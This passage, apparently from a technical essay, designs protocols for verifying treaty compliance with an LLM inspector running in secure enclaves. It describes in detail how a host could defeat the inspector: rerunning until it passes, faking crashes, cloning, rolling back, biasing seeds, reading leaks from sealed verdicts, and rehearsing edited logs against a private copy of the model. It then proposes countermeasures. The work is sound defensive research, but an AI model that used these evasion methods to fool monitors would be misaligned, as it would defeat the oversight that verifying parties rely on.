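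| One-time program | Refuses a second run | One run per box supplied | The run is lost, so the host needs a new box |

No defence that relies only on local hardware works against copies on different machines. A treaty host can buy more servers, so the verifying party itself has to choose the inspector, by registering a key, issuing a token or supplying the machine.

Honest crashes are harder to handle because they can look the same as deliberate shutdowns. CloneBuster and leases let the inspector restart without permission, so a host can cut the power after a bad verdict and try again. Registered keys, tokens and one-time boxes prevent this by making the host ask the verifying party for each new attempt. But the verifying party has a registered key and no verdict whether the last inspector crashed or the host switched it off just after it returned "not compliant", so it can't tell which happened.

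Letting the verifier accept a fixed number of replacements is a reasonable compromise. If it refused them all, one power failure would end the month's inspection, and if it accepted them all, the host could rerun the job until it passed. With a 5% false-pass probability, allowing two replacements a month would lower the evidential value of a pass from 19 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

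## Fixing the inputs and the randomness before the run

The verifying party would not have to limit replacement inspectors if every run on the March logs returned the same verdict. A crash would not harm an honest host or help a dishonest one that faked it. For every run to return the same verdict, the two states have to fix the logs and the model's random numbers before the inspector starts.

For each possible next token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a method for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised, most modern serving software then adds a random number gᵢ to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

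next token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

T is the temperature. The software computes each gᵢ from a seed, so the same seed and scores always give the same token.

### The protocol in order

For the March inspection, the steps are as follows:

1. The two states fix the inspector's code, weights, prompt and rules, and the hardware and software it will run on.
2. At the end of the month, the host sends a commitment to its logs, c = H(logs ‖ salt). The salt is a long random number that stops the rival from testing guesses about the logs.
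3. The verifying party records c as the only commitment for March, and then sends a random challenge r.
4. The inspector checks that the logs and salt match c, and computes the seed s = H(r ‖ c).
5. It takes all its random numbers from s and reaches a verdict.
6. It signs c, r and the verdict together, and the verifying party accepts no report with a different c or r.

A violator that passes with 5% of seeds still has a 5% chance of drawing one of them, but it gets only one draw. A pass is 19-to-1 evidence of compliance no matter how many times the host runs the inspector.

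An honest host with an unlucky seed fails every rerun, because each rerun uses the same seed. Allowing a new seed on appeal would give a dishonest host another chance to pass. The states can reduce the effect of luck by having the inspector derive eleven seeds from s, run once with each, and report the majority verdict. The host can repeat these runs but will get the same verdict, because s determines all eleven seeds.

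A fixed seed can also repeat a technical failure. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software could not read the verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, which led Ayyagari to enforce a fixed answer format. An unreadable answer in a seeded inspection would stay unreadable on every rerun, giving the host an excuse to ask for a new seed. The rules should therefore specify in advance which verdict an unreadable answer counts as.

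### What goes wrong in another order

If the verifying party sends r before the host commits to its logs, the host can compute the seed for any version of the logs and try versions on a private copy of the inspector until one passes. It does not have to edit the logs, because a new salt changes c and therefore the seed. Leaving c out of the seed would stop the host from changing the seed with a new salt, but the host could still reorder two log entries to change the model's scores and try again.

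*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for checking random parts of a language model's computation, warns that a commitment only stops the host from changing it once the other side has accepted it, and does not prevent this search. The host keeps the same advantage if it can register many commitments and choose one after the challenge appears, pick which of several past random numbers to use, or retry under a new session name. Step 3 therefore allows one commitment per month.

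If the inspector runs before the challenge arrives, the host has to supply the seed and can try seeds until one passes. If the parties settle the rules after the run, the host can argue for a pass mark that its result meets. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a protocol with the second weakness. Each operator publishes a hash of the checking rules, but only together with the hash of the output, so an outsider cannot confirm that the rules came first.

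### A seed that neither side controls

The host has reason to object if its rival alone chooses r. The rival cannot read the logs, but it knows c and can compute the seed for any r. If the inspector ends by choosing between two words at a known position, the rival can search for a seed whose random numbers strongly favour "not compliant" there. At temperature 1, the largest advantage it can expect to find in M tries is about ln M, which is enough to change the verdict even when the model gives "compliant" a probability of up to about 1 − 1/M. With a million tries, the rival could make a host fail even if that probability was 99.999%. Software that discards unlikely words before the draw would limit this attack.

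The two sides can avoid the problem by each contributing a long random number:

1. The verifying party chooses b and sends its hash, H(b).
2. The host sends c and its own number, a.
3. The verifying party reveals b, and both sides compute r = H(a ‖ b).

The verifying party fixed b and the host fixed a and c, each before learning the other's values. Neither can steer r, even if the other chose its values carelessly, as long as the other kept them secret.

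They could instead use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The agreement would specify the first number published after the host's deadline, so the host could not choose among several. A third state could later check that the parties used the right number. Both sides would have to trust the beacon's operator not to give one of them the number early, unless they hashed the beacon's number together with a and b.

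*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models that run on many people's computers, derives its random number by hashing all the participants' commitments together once everyone has posted one. Its security argument treats the number as unpredictable when each participant commits. But if the last participant can see the other commitments first, it can compute the number for many possible commitments of its own and post the one whose result it prefers. In a treaty inspection where only the host commits, the host would control the number completely.

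The last party to act can also refuse to continue if it dislikes the outcome. If the host revealed its number, a, last, it could first compute r, run the inspector privately and learn the verdict. If the verdict was bad, it could claim to have lost a and ask to start again, which would give a violator a new r and another chance to pass.

The three-step exchange instead makes the verifying party reveal last. This is safer because that party cannot work out the verdict without the logs, unless its spies have stolen them. Once the verifying party reveals b, the host learns the verdict first and can still refuse to send the report. The agreement can make refusing pointless by keeping the same a, b and c for every later attempt and treating a missing verdict as a failure.

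### What a fixed seed does not fix

The seed determines the random numbers gᵢ but not the scores ℓᵢ, which can change slightly from run to run because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor makes billions of additions for each token, and it may order them differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is handling together.

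According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), online models give different answers to the same prompt mainly because batch size varies. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. In their own experiments with shared seeds, more than 98% of tokens matched when they checked one set-up against another.

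A single mismatch can still change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The two answers to a request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference. When an inspector writes long reasoning before its verdict, a rounding difference has many chances to change the output.

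A short verdict is more stable than the numbers behind it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, two of the models that always repeated their choice reproduced their numbers exactly on only 36% and 62% of items. The largest change in probability was 0.09, which would matter only in a close case. Such cases occur, since one of the 29 questions in Yagubyan's test still had a 50% rate of unusual verdicts at temperature zero.

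A treaty host controls the machine, so if it can run other requests alongside the inspector's, it can vary the batch size and look for a combination of sizes that passes. With eight possible sizes at each of 1,000 steps, it would have more combinations than it could ever try, though most would give the same answer.

This variation is not truly random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results, even on different physical cards from two cloud companies, by keeping the same type of graphics processor, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among processors. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, which an agreement should ban because their order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

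Cankaya proposes that operators record the batch size at every step so that a checker can reproduce the calculation exactly. The checker does not need the same chip, because Cankaya also wrote software for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four NVIDIA chip models. A replay would reveal a host that lied about its batch size, but not one that tried twenty batch sizes and truthfully recorded the one that passed, so the agreement has to fix the batch size before the run.

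Serving software from 2025 and 2026 can remove the effect of batch size altogether, and the resulting slowdown is shrinking. The usual method is batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Cankaya estimates that an early version reduced throughput by about 20% and reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 model, while Gond and colleagues measured a loss of up to 56% in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups and redoes any that differ. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) pad every batch to one size while the model writes its answer. In one test, a step took 33 milliseconds with this method, 88 with batch-invariant routines and 19 with no guarantee of identical results. These methods do not make results identical across different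 hardware or software versions, so the agreement must still fix both. A monthly inspector does not need to be fast, so it can also run alone to avoid sharing batches.

The host may have other ways to influence a seeded run:

- Timing. If the inspector stops after ten hours, the host can slow the machine so that it reads fewer files. A limit on the number of steps prevents this.
- Tool responses. An inspector that searches folders or runs commands receives its answers from software that the host may control. Alimoğlu's protocol records each outside response and supplies the same one on replay, but this shows only that the run matches the record, and the response itself could be false. The inspector's tools should therefore run inside the enclave and use only the committed logs, with no clock or network.
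- Local settings. In an early test, Alimoğlu's software picked up settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to one question came out almost unrelated. The measurement has to cover such settings.
- Bookkeeping of random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that some software skips the random draw when only one token remains possible. A rounding difference that removes or adds a candidate could then shift every later draw. Computing each draw directly from the seed and the token's position avoids this.

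Accepting reruns that are only similar would be a poor substitute for requiring exact repetition. Alimoğlu tested a fixed limit on how far two answers may differ in meaning. The test accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions, but it also accepted 27 of 29 answers fabricated for the same question. "Compliant" and "not compliant" reports about the same logs could be similar enough to pass this kind of test.

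### Rehearsing on a private copy

A host can tailor its evidence even if the job is perfectly repeatable. If the inspector's weights are public, the host can test edited logs on its own copy before it commits to anything. At temperature zero, with everything else fixed, the official run will give the same verdict as the private test, so determinism helps the host by removing the risk that logs that passed in private will fail officially.

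Taking the seed from a later challenge restores some of that risk. The host cannot test its logs with the real seed in advance, but it can try many seeds of its own to estimate how often each version passes. Suppose one edit in a thousand yields logs that pass with 90% of seeds, while the others pass with 5%. A host that tests 3,000 edits with five seeds each will very probably find one of the 90% edits. At $120 a run, those 15,000 runs would cost $1.8 million. At temperature zero, if one edit in a thousand passed, the host would need only 3,000 runs, costing $360,000, and would know the result in advance.

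The basic protocol therefore protects against lucky draws but not against tailored evidence. After a successful rehearsal, a host's false-pass probability is 90%, so limiting it to one official draw does little to prevent a false pass. The verifying party needs to make the host commit before it has time to rehearse, or leave it unsure what to rehearse for.

### Challenging records that already exist

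Two proposals from 2026 have operators commit to records as work happens and let others challenge them later. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also by Cankaya, devices on the network cables of a data centre hash all the traffic that enters and leaves its AI servers. The verifying party receives the hashes immediately, while the host keeps the data. The process continues as follows:

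1. The verifying party chooses some of the hashes at random, possibly months later.
2. The host puts the matching data into a sealed room that contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
3. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI work and looks for violations, possibly with an AI inspector.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the result at the same time.

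If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the host fails the challenge outright. If a rerun gives a different output or the computers disagree, the two sides investigate. The host therefore never sees the official verdict in private, so it cannot discard one. The design requires a guarded room in the host's building and a large amount of new equipment because it does not rely on enclaves.

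A host that must commit every hour has little time to test thousands of edits. It could still prepare software that writes misleading records from the start, and Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker can practise on a replica of the whole system. But the verifying party can examine old records with inspection software built after the host committed, which the host could not have practised against.

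Random selection helps when a violation leaves traces in many records. If a fraction f of the records shows it and the inspector misses each such record with probability p, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f(1 − p))ⁿ

If 1% of records are bad (f = 1%) and the inspector catches every bad record it checks, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the host has rehearsed its edits so well that 90% of the bad records pass, the chance falls to 26%, and the verifying party needs 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. An inspector that wrongly fails 5% of good records would also flag about 15 of an honest host's 300, far more than the three bad records expected in a violator's sample. Random selection therefore needs an inspector that rarely fails good records, or a reliable second check.

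Alimoğlu's protocol uses a public blockchain instead of network devices. An operator publishes hashes of the input, output and surrounding conditions of each step in an AI pipeline, and anyone who doubts a step can rerun it several times and compare the results. Each entry contains a reference to the previous one, so the operator cannot later insert an entry between existing ones. The blockchain accepts only one entry per operator for each combination of job, step and input, which should stop retries.

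The operator can get around the limit on entries by publishing the same work twice under different names, because it supplies the job's name. While offline, it can also prepare two versions of its records and publish only one. In a treaty inspection, the verifying party should therefore assign the job names and set short deadlines for entries. The verifying party would also need an enclave or a sealed room for the reruns, because Alimoğlu's challengers have to read the original data.

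Setting the target after the commitment makes cheating harder. In one experiment, Alimoğlu replaced the fixed limit on differences with one calculated afresh for each challenge, so the limit did not exist when the attacker committed. The check caught an attacker designed to beat it in 11 of 15 attempts, but four successes in 15 would still be too many for a treaty.

The challenge could also determine which model does the inspection. Suppose the two states approve three different models, and the seed selects one after the host commits. An edit that fools two of them would pass two times in three, so a host that wants to be sure of passing has to find an edit that fools all three. If one edit in a thousand fooled each model and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a billion would fool all three. But models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, and the host can test edits against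 all three if their weights are public.

Honest hosts would also face more uncertainty, because models disagree about difficult cases. Ayyagari tested 15 predictions that one AI model would rank above another. The main judge confirmed 12 of them in every rerun, but only eight were confirmed by every judge that evaluated them. If the seed picks one inspector, a compliant host with unusual logs could pass or fail depending on which model it gets. Running all three and taking the majority verdict would reduce that risk, but a dishonest host would then have to fool only two.

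## Accounting for every run, including those without a verdict

A fixed seed makes every finished run on the March logs return the same verdict, but it has no effect on a run that never finishes. A host that expects a "not compliant" verdict can cut the power, report a crash and ask for another attempt, or say nothing. The verifying party therefore needs completeness, the guarantee that nobody is withholding another verdict on the same job.

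To check completeness, the verifying party has to match each run the host started to an outcome that the party received, either a verdict or a recorded failure to deliver one. The account is complete if every started run has an outcome. A log of verdicts alone is not enough, because it has no entry for a run that stopped early.

### Why a log of results is not enough

Bicakci's 2026 design for scoring research proposals has this gap. The funding agency operates the enclave, which signs a bundle containing the scores, the hashes of the proposal and the measurement. After the bundle leaves the enclave, the agency writes it to an append-only log. The log is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root hash at the top. Anyone with an earlier root can detect if the agency later deletes or changes an entry.

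The agency can read the scores before it writes them to the log. Suppose an official wants a friend's proposal to score 80 and it scores 71. The official discards the bundle, relaunches the enclave until the proposal scores at least 80, and logs that bundle. It passes all five checks that Bicakci sets out for an auditor, because each check covers only that bundle.

The design also has an earlier log, in which the agency records the hashes of each proposal before the enclave receives it. This stops the agency from secretly swapping the proposal, but one entry can cover any number of launches. Bicakci analyses six threats, including hidden instructions in proposals and altered scores, but not reruns or aborted runs. The fix could be small, because the enclave already checks the proposal's hash against the earlier log. It could also be made to start only if that log has an entry for that specific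 launch.

### Recording a run before it begins

Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, describes a device that leaves a record whenever somebody uses it. Ryan wanted authorities to be able to decrypt private data when necessary, but not without the data's owners being able to find out. The device holds the decryption key and uses it only after receiving proof that the request is in an append-only log. If an inspector takes the place of the device, the March inspection starts like this:

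1. The host adds an entry to the log with the job's name, the hash of the encrypted March logs and the inspector's public key.
2. The log's operator returns the new root, a proof that the entry is in the log, and a proof that the log still contains everything that was there when the inspector last saw it.
3. The inspector checks both proofs, stores the new root and only then decrypts the evidence.

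If the host cuts the power after step 3, the entry remains. If it does so earlier, the inspector has not read anything, so the host has no verdict to hide.

The log's operator could cheat by keeping two versions, one for the inspector and one for the verifying party. Each version would be append-only, so both proofs would be valid. To expose this, Ryan has the device sign its stored root together with an unpredictable value, such as a hash of random numbers from the users. The users then compare the signed root with their own. If they cannot reach the device or the log, Ryan advises them to assume the agreement has broken down.

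Ryan's device stores the last root between uses. An inspector that loses its stored state at each restart would accept an old copy of the log, so the verifying party should send the inspector the latest root along with the nonce.

Other designs spread out the power to permit a run. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a system that divides the decryption key among several trustees, an agreed number of whom can decrypt together. Trustees use their shares only after checking the log. In *Cycles Protocol* (2025), a system for clearing debts, an enclave may run only with explicit permission from a blockchain. This stops an operator from running it repeatedly on slightly different inputs to extract secrets.

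Google uses a related method in production. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs in enclaves may process. A key-management service, which also runs in several enclaves, gives those programs the decryption keys and records how much each upload has been used. The keys and the usage record are in the same database, so an operator that wiped the record by restarting the service would also lose the keys. A treaty body could likewise store the record of runs with the keys, so that anyone who erased the record would lose access to the data.

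Google's service counts a result when it is released rather than when the run begins. A program can produce an encrypted result without changing the record, but nobody can decrypt the result until the record is updated. This is enough for privacy, because an unreadable result reveals nothing about the phones' owners. In an inspection, however, the unread result may be the "not compliant" verdict that the verifying party needs, so each run has to be recorded when it starts.

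Another difference is that Google receives the phone data only in encrypted form, whereas a treaty host has its own logs in plain text. The host can run a private copy of the inspector on them without recording the run in a start log. A start log can therefore cover only official runs, which are those that could produce a verdict the verifying party would accept. To make the start entry unavoidable for those runs, the inspector must need something the host doesn't have.

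### Tickets, sealed verdicts and deadlines

The verifying party can supply this missing item with a numbered job ticket, which lists the job, the host's commitment to its logs and a deadline. As in the defence against clones, an inspector redeems the ticket by registering its launch key and receives the secret it needs to open the logs. Only one key can be registered per ticket, so the host cannot use one challenge for many runs.

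The list of used tickets can be reliable even if whoever keeps it is dishonest. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, has a log that accepts each identifier only once. Before adding an identifier, the data centre must prove to a random group of security chips that the log does not already contain it. This protects against a dishonest data centre as long as at least one honest chip checks each addition.

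A ticket alone doesn't stop a host from reading a bad verdict, discarding it and claiming that the machine crashed. The inspector should encrypt its verdict to the verifying party before the verdict leaves the enclave. The host then has to forward the verdict without being able to read it, and if it drops the message and requests another ticket, it may be discarding a passing verdict.

Even with sealing, the host can prevent a verdict from arriving. A violator with only a 5% chance of passing would rather have no verdict than forward one that is probably bad. The agreement should therefore count a redeemed ticket against the host if no verdict arrives by the deadline, so that unplugging the inspector is no better for the host than failing.

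The host may object to sending its rival a message that the host cannot read, as with encrypted messages to replicas. The verifying party could use a new key pair for each ticket and publish the private key after the job. The host could then confirm that the message contained only a verdict.

The verifying party might also falsely deny receiving the verdict. To prevent this, the host can send the sealed verdict to an append-only log run by a neutral party, whose signed receipt proves that the host delivered the verdict by the deadline.

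### Ways to guess a sealed verdict

The Memoir paper warns that a host might guess an encrypted result from its size or from how long it took to compute. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet block these two side channels or a third, memory access patterns. Any of the three could help a host decide whether to fake a crash.

- Length. "Not compliant" is four characters longer than "compliant", and many kinds of encryption preserve that difference. An explanation of a violation could be pages longer than a clean report. The inspector should pad every message to the same size.
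- Time. The inspector should always process and write the same number of tokens, filling any remainder with dummy work. A fixed finishing time would be less reliable, because the host may control the clock and can measure how much electricity the machine uses.
- Access. If the inspector returns to one file five times, the host can see the requests to its disk. Loading all the logs into protected memory at the start avoids this. Hiding the pattern of access within that memory is harder, and Cheu and colleagues describe the work on side channels as ongoing.

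Even a partial leak helps the host. Suppose the host may use up to three tickets and the inspector passes a violator with probability p on each independent run. The host recognises a fraction d of bad verdicts before forwarding them and never mistakes a good verdict for a bad one. It fakes a crash whenever it recognises a bad verdict, except on the last run, when it has nothing to lose by forwarding the message. Its chance of passing is

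P = p(1 + q + q²), where q = (1 − p)d

With p = 5%, the result depends on the leak as follows:

| Share of bad verdicts the host can recognise | Chance that a violator passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 12.9% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

Extra tickets help the host only if something about the sealed verdict leaks, because otherwise the host has no basis for choosing between runs. A complete leak has the same effect as making the verdict public.

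If the host knows the random seed, it can learn the verdict by repeating the run on a private copy, since it has the logs and may have the model's weights. The verifying party should encrypt its part of the seed so that only the inspector can read it, and reveal it to the host only after the verdict arrives. The host can still estimate its chances of passing by trying other seeds privately, so encryption hides the verdict much better in close cases than for blatant violations.

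### How many runs to allow

A rule against missing verdicts also penalizes honest hosts whose runs crash. If 2% of runs crash and the host gets one ticket a month, an honest host has about a 22% chance of missing at least one verdict in a year. With up to three tickets a month, it misses a month's verdict only if all three runs crash, which has a probability of eight in a million if the crashes are unrelated. Real crashes often have a common cause, such as a faulty power supply, so the agreement should also allow the host to request a human inspection.

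The cost of this leniency has a simple upper limit. Let Aᵢ be the event that run i wrongly clears a violator, and suppose this has probability at most p for every permitted run. The chance that at least one of m runs clears the violator is then

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ) ≤ m × p

The sum counts a case twice if two runs clear the violator, so any error makes it too high. The bound doesn't require the runs to be independent. It also assumes the worst case for leaks, in which the host sees every verdict and chooses among them.

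Suppose the two states allow three runs and want a violator's chance of passing to stay below 1%. They need

p ≤ 0.01 / 3 ≈ 0.33%

If the runs were independent, the exact limit would be 0.334%, so the simpler bound is only slightly looser. An inspector with a 5% false-pass probability has a bound of 15%, which is far too high. The states would have to make the inspector stricter or more accurate, or have each run combine several opinions.

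They would also have to test the inspector more thoroughly. They would need about 900 staged violations with no false passes to be 95% confident that p is below 0.33%. If they allowed only one run, a limit of 1% would be enough, and that would take about 300. The staged violations also have to resemble what a real violator would submit, which is much harder than staging a large number of them.

The bound fails if the host can improve its evidence between attempts. A host that edits its logs after each failure may have a much higher chance of passing on the third run than on the first. Every ticket for March should therefore reference the same commitment to the logs.

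Resuming an interrupted run can be better than starting a new one. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule Google uses when it trains keyboard models in enclaves. In the paper's example, a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every ten rounds and saves encrypted recovery data after each round. If it fails during round 206, a replacement may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205. It may not go back further, because it would then release a second version of the round-200 model. The program adds random noise to protect people's privacy, and two noisy versions would reveal more than one.

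Google's key service enforces this by updating its record in the same step as each release. An inspector could likewise save its progress after every batch of logs, so that a crash in the fourteenth hour would not force it to start over. It could resume from any saved point until the verdict left the enclave, but not after that. The replacement inspector would have a new key, so the verifying party would still have to approve it and record the interruption.

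### Testing for too many crashes or too much luck

Statistics might reveal a host that abuses these allowances. Hyperledger Sawtooth, the blockchain system with the misused counter, tried this for its election scheme, Proof of Elapsed Time, in which the shortest random wait wins. Anderson (2018), in *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)*, lists three extra checks against cheating:

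- The Z test looks for participants that win too often.
- The C test makes a new participant wait for C blocks before it can win, so that nobody gains by constantly joining under new names.
- The K test requires a participant to renew its certification after it has published K blocks.

A standard version of the Z test compares a participant's w wins in n blocks with its fair share f of the wins:

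z = (w − nf) / √(nf(1 − f))

With 100 equal participants, each should win about 10 of 1,000 blocks, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the limit is z = 3, the test catches a participant that wins 20 blocks but misses one that wins 19, nearly twice its fair share.

*Consensus in the Age of Blockchains* (2017) reports that the designers of Sawtooth and of a similar system thought statistical analysis of new blocks was enough to detect compromised chips. In *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found ways to cheat with uncompromised chips and pointed out that the Z test misses anyone who stays under its limit.

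One of Wang and colleagues' attacks still worked in principle after Sawtooth's developers fixed the counter. The network accepts certificates for a while after the first one arrives, to allow for slow connections. A participant with a short waiting time can use this period to repeat the wait and produce several certificates. Each leads to a different waiting time in the next round, and the participant can check these times before choosing a certificate to publish. The researchers calculated that a winning participant would have time for at least two certificates in about 73% of cases and at least four in 40%. In a network of 100, its chance of also winning the next round would rise from 1% to 29%.

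The POETA paper traces the problem to the enclave revealing each waiting time as soon as it is drawn, which lets a participant preview several draws and keep the best. POETA, the proposed replacement, prevents this by revealing the time only as it passes. A sealed verdict likewise withholds the result until the host can no longer choose which run to keep.

If honest inspection runs crash 2% of the time, the chance of three or more crashes in twelve monthly runs is about 0.15%. A treaty body that investigated every site with at least three crashes in a year would therefore seldom investigate an honest one, though with 500 sites it should expect roughly three false alarms every four years. But a host could fake two crashes without triggering an investigation, and use both in the month when it had something to hide. Counting crashes therefore cannot replace a low limit on runs.

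Checking whether a host passes suspiciously often is less promising. If compliant hosts pass 95% of inspections, each has a 54% chance of passing twelve in a row, so that streak is not suspicious. The chance falls below 5% only at 59 passes in a row, which would take nearly five years of monthly inspections. Even then, the host might just keep unusually tidy logs. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) is more optimistic about detecting manipulation in another kind of blockchain lottery, but a blockchain has far more than twelve draws a year.

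### The auditor-in-a-box prototype

The auditor-in-a-box, a 2026 prototype that uses an open language model as a judge inside an enclave, publishes repeated attempts. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the underlying protocol, in which both parties sign a plan before anything runs. The plan lists the inputs, every step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either a task for a named model or a short Python program. The machine evaluates only questions in the plan, and both parties must sign again if the plan changes.

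In the demonstration, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. The machine checks the question, classifies the messages and releases only the totals.

If the classifier flags something by mistake, the flagged party can appeal in two ways. It can correct the detail that caused the mistake, such as a typing error, and rerun the classifier. Or it can propose a second question, for example to show that what looks like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product. The designers argue that a wrongly flagged party should always have some evidence that clears it. They therefore think the classifier can be very sensitive, since appeals will correct its false alarms.

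Appeals also give a dishonest party an official way to keep rerunning the classifier until an edit works. To address this, the design records every rejected question and every appeal, successful or not, in a public, append-only ledger. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A party that keeps retrying until it passes would have many recorded rejections, whereas an honest party should have only an occasional correction.

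The ledger is much closer to complete than a log of final results because it also records when a party submits data, which could reveal some jobs that never produced a verdict. But a public record deters a party only if it expects consequences, and the designers assume that neither side wants to be caught. A treaty would need to specify how many rejections lead to a human inspection.

The bound of m × p is little use here, because each appeal changes the evidence. The host chooses the edit and can test edits on its own copy of the model first. If a rehearsed appeal succeeds half the time, two appeals raise the bound to 100%. The verifying party could reduce this risk by choosing the follow-up question itself or by sending appeals to human inspectors.

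The designers acknowledge that anyone can sign in to the prototype as both demonstration parties and see each side's data. The machine does not save plans or user data, so a restart may erase them. A treaty version would have to keep its ledger elsewhere, or the host could erase the record of rejections by cutting the power. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has tried to yet. The system also depends on sound hardware and a model that classifies faithfully. The designers say an arrangement between the United States and China would need a closer look at vulnerabilities.

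They also distinguish between proving that an agreed check took place and proving that nothing else is going on. For the second, they rely on an outside evaluator who has access to the company's systems and returns periodically, because a ledger inside one machine cannot record what happens on others.

### One protocol against all five attacks

The two states can combine these measures with a fixed seed and a new key for each launch. For March, the protocol would run as follows:

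1. The states agree on the inspector's code, weights, prompt, rules, hardware type and batch size. They also agree on a deadline and a limit of three tickets. A neutral party operates an append-only log that both can read.
2. The verifying party chooses a random number b and posts its hash. The host then posts its own random number, a, and a commitment c to its logs.
3. The verifying party posts a ticket with a new random serial number t, the commitment c and the deadline.
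4. The host launches the inspector, which creates a key pair and obtains a hardware report covering the public key and t. The verifying party checks the report and posts the key as the only one for this ticket.
5. The verifying party encrypts b to that key and posts the result in the log. This entry marks the start of the run. If the machine crashes before this point, the ticket remains unused.
6. The inspector checks b against its posted hash and the logs against c. It computes r = H(a ‖ b), derives its seed from r and c, and does a fixed amount of work.
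7. The inspector signs the verdict together with t, c and r, pads the message and encrypts it to the verifying party. The host posts this sealed verdict in the log.
8. The verifying party opens the verdict and then reveals b and the decryption key, so that the host can check both the message and the run.
9. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the host may request another ticket with the same a, b and c. After three tickets without a verdict, the host fails and human inspectors visit.

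Each attack now meets a different obstacle:

- Replay. The host submits February's sealed verdict. The verifying party rejects it because the signature covers February's serial number. This depends on the verifying party never repeating a serial number.
- Rollback. The host restores an old copy of the inspector's disk. This gains it nothing, because the count of tickets is in the neutral log. This depends on the log's operator not removing entries or showing the two states different versions.
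- Cloning. The host starts ten inspectors. Only one has the registered key, so the others cannot decrypt b and will not open the logs. This depends on the verifying party registering one key per ticket, and on the private key never leaving the enclave.
- Selective rerunning. The host reports crashes to obtain all three tickets. Every run has the same logs and seed, so all three verdicts should be identical. This depends on the computation repeating exactly. If it does not, the host still cannot read the verdicts, and even if it could, its chance of a false pass would be at most 3p. That limit in turn depends on the states having measured p correctly.
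- Aborting. The host expects to fail and cuts the power. The start entry remains in the log without a verdict, and after the third such entry the host fails. This depends on both states being able to reach the log, and on the verifying party being willing to enforce the rule when the host blames a power cut.
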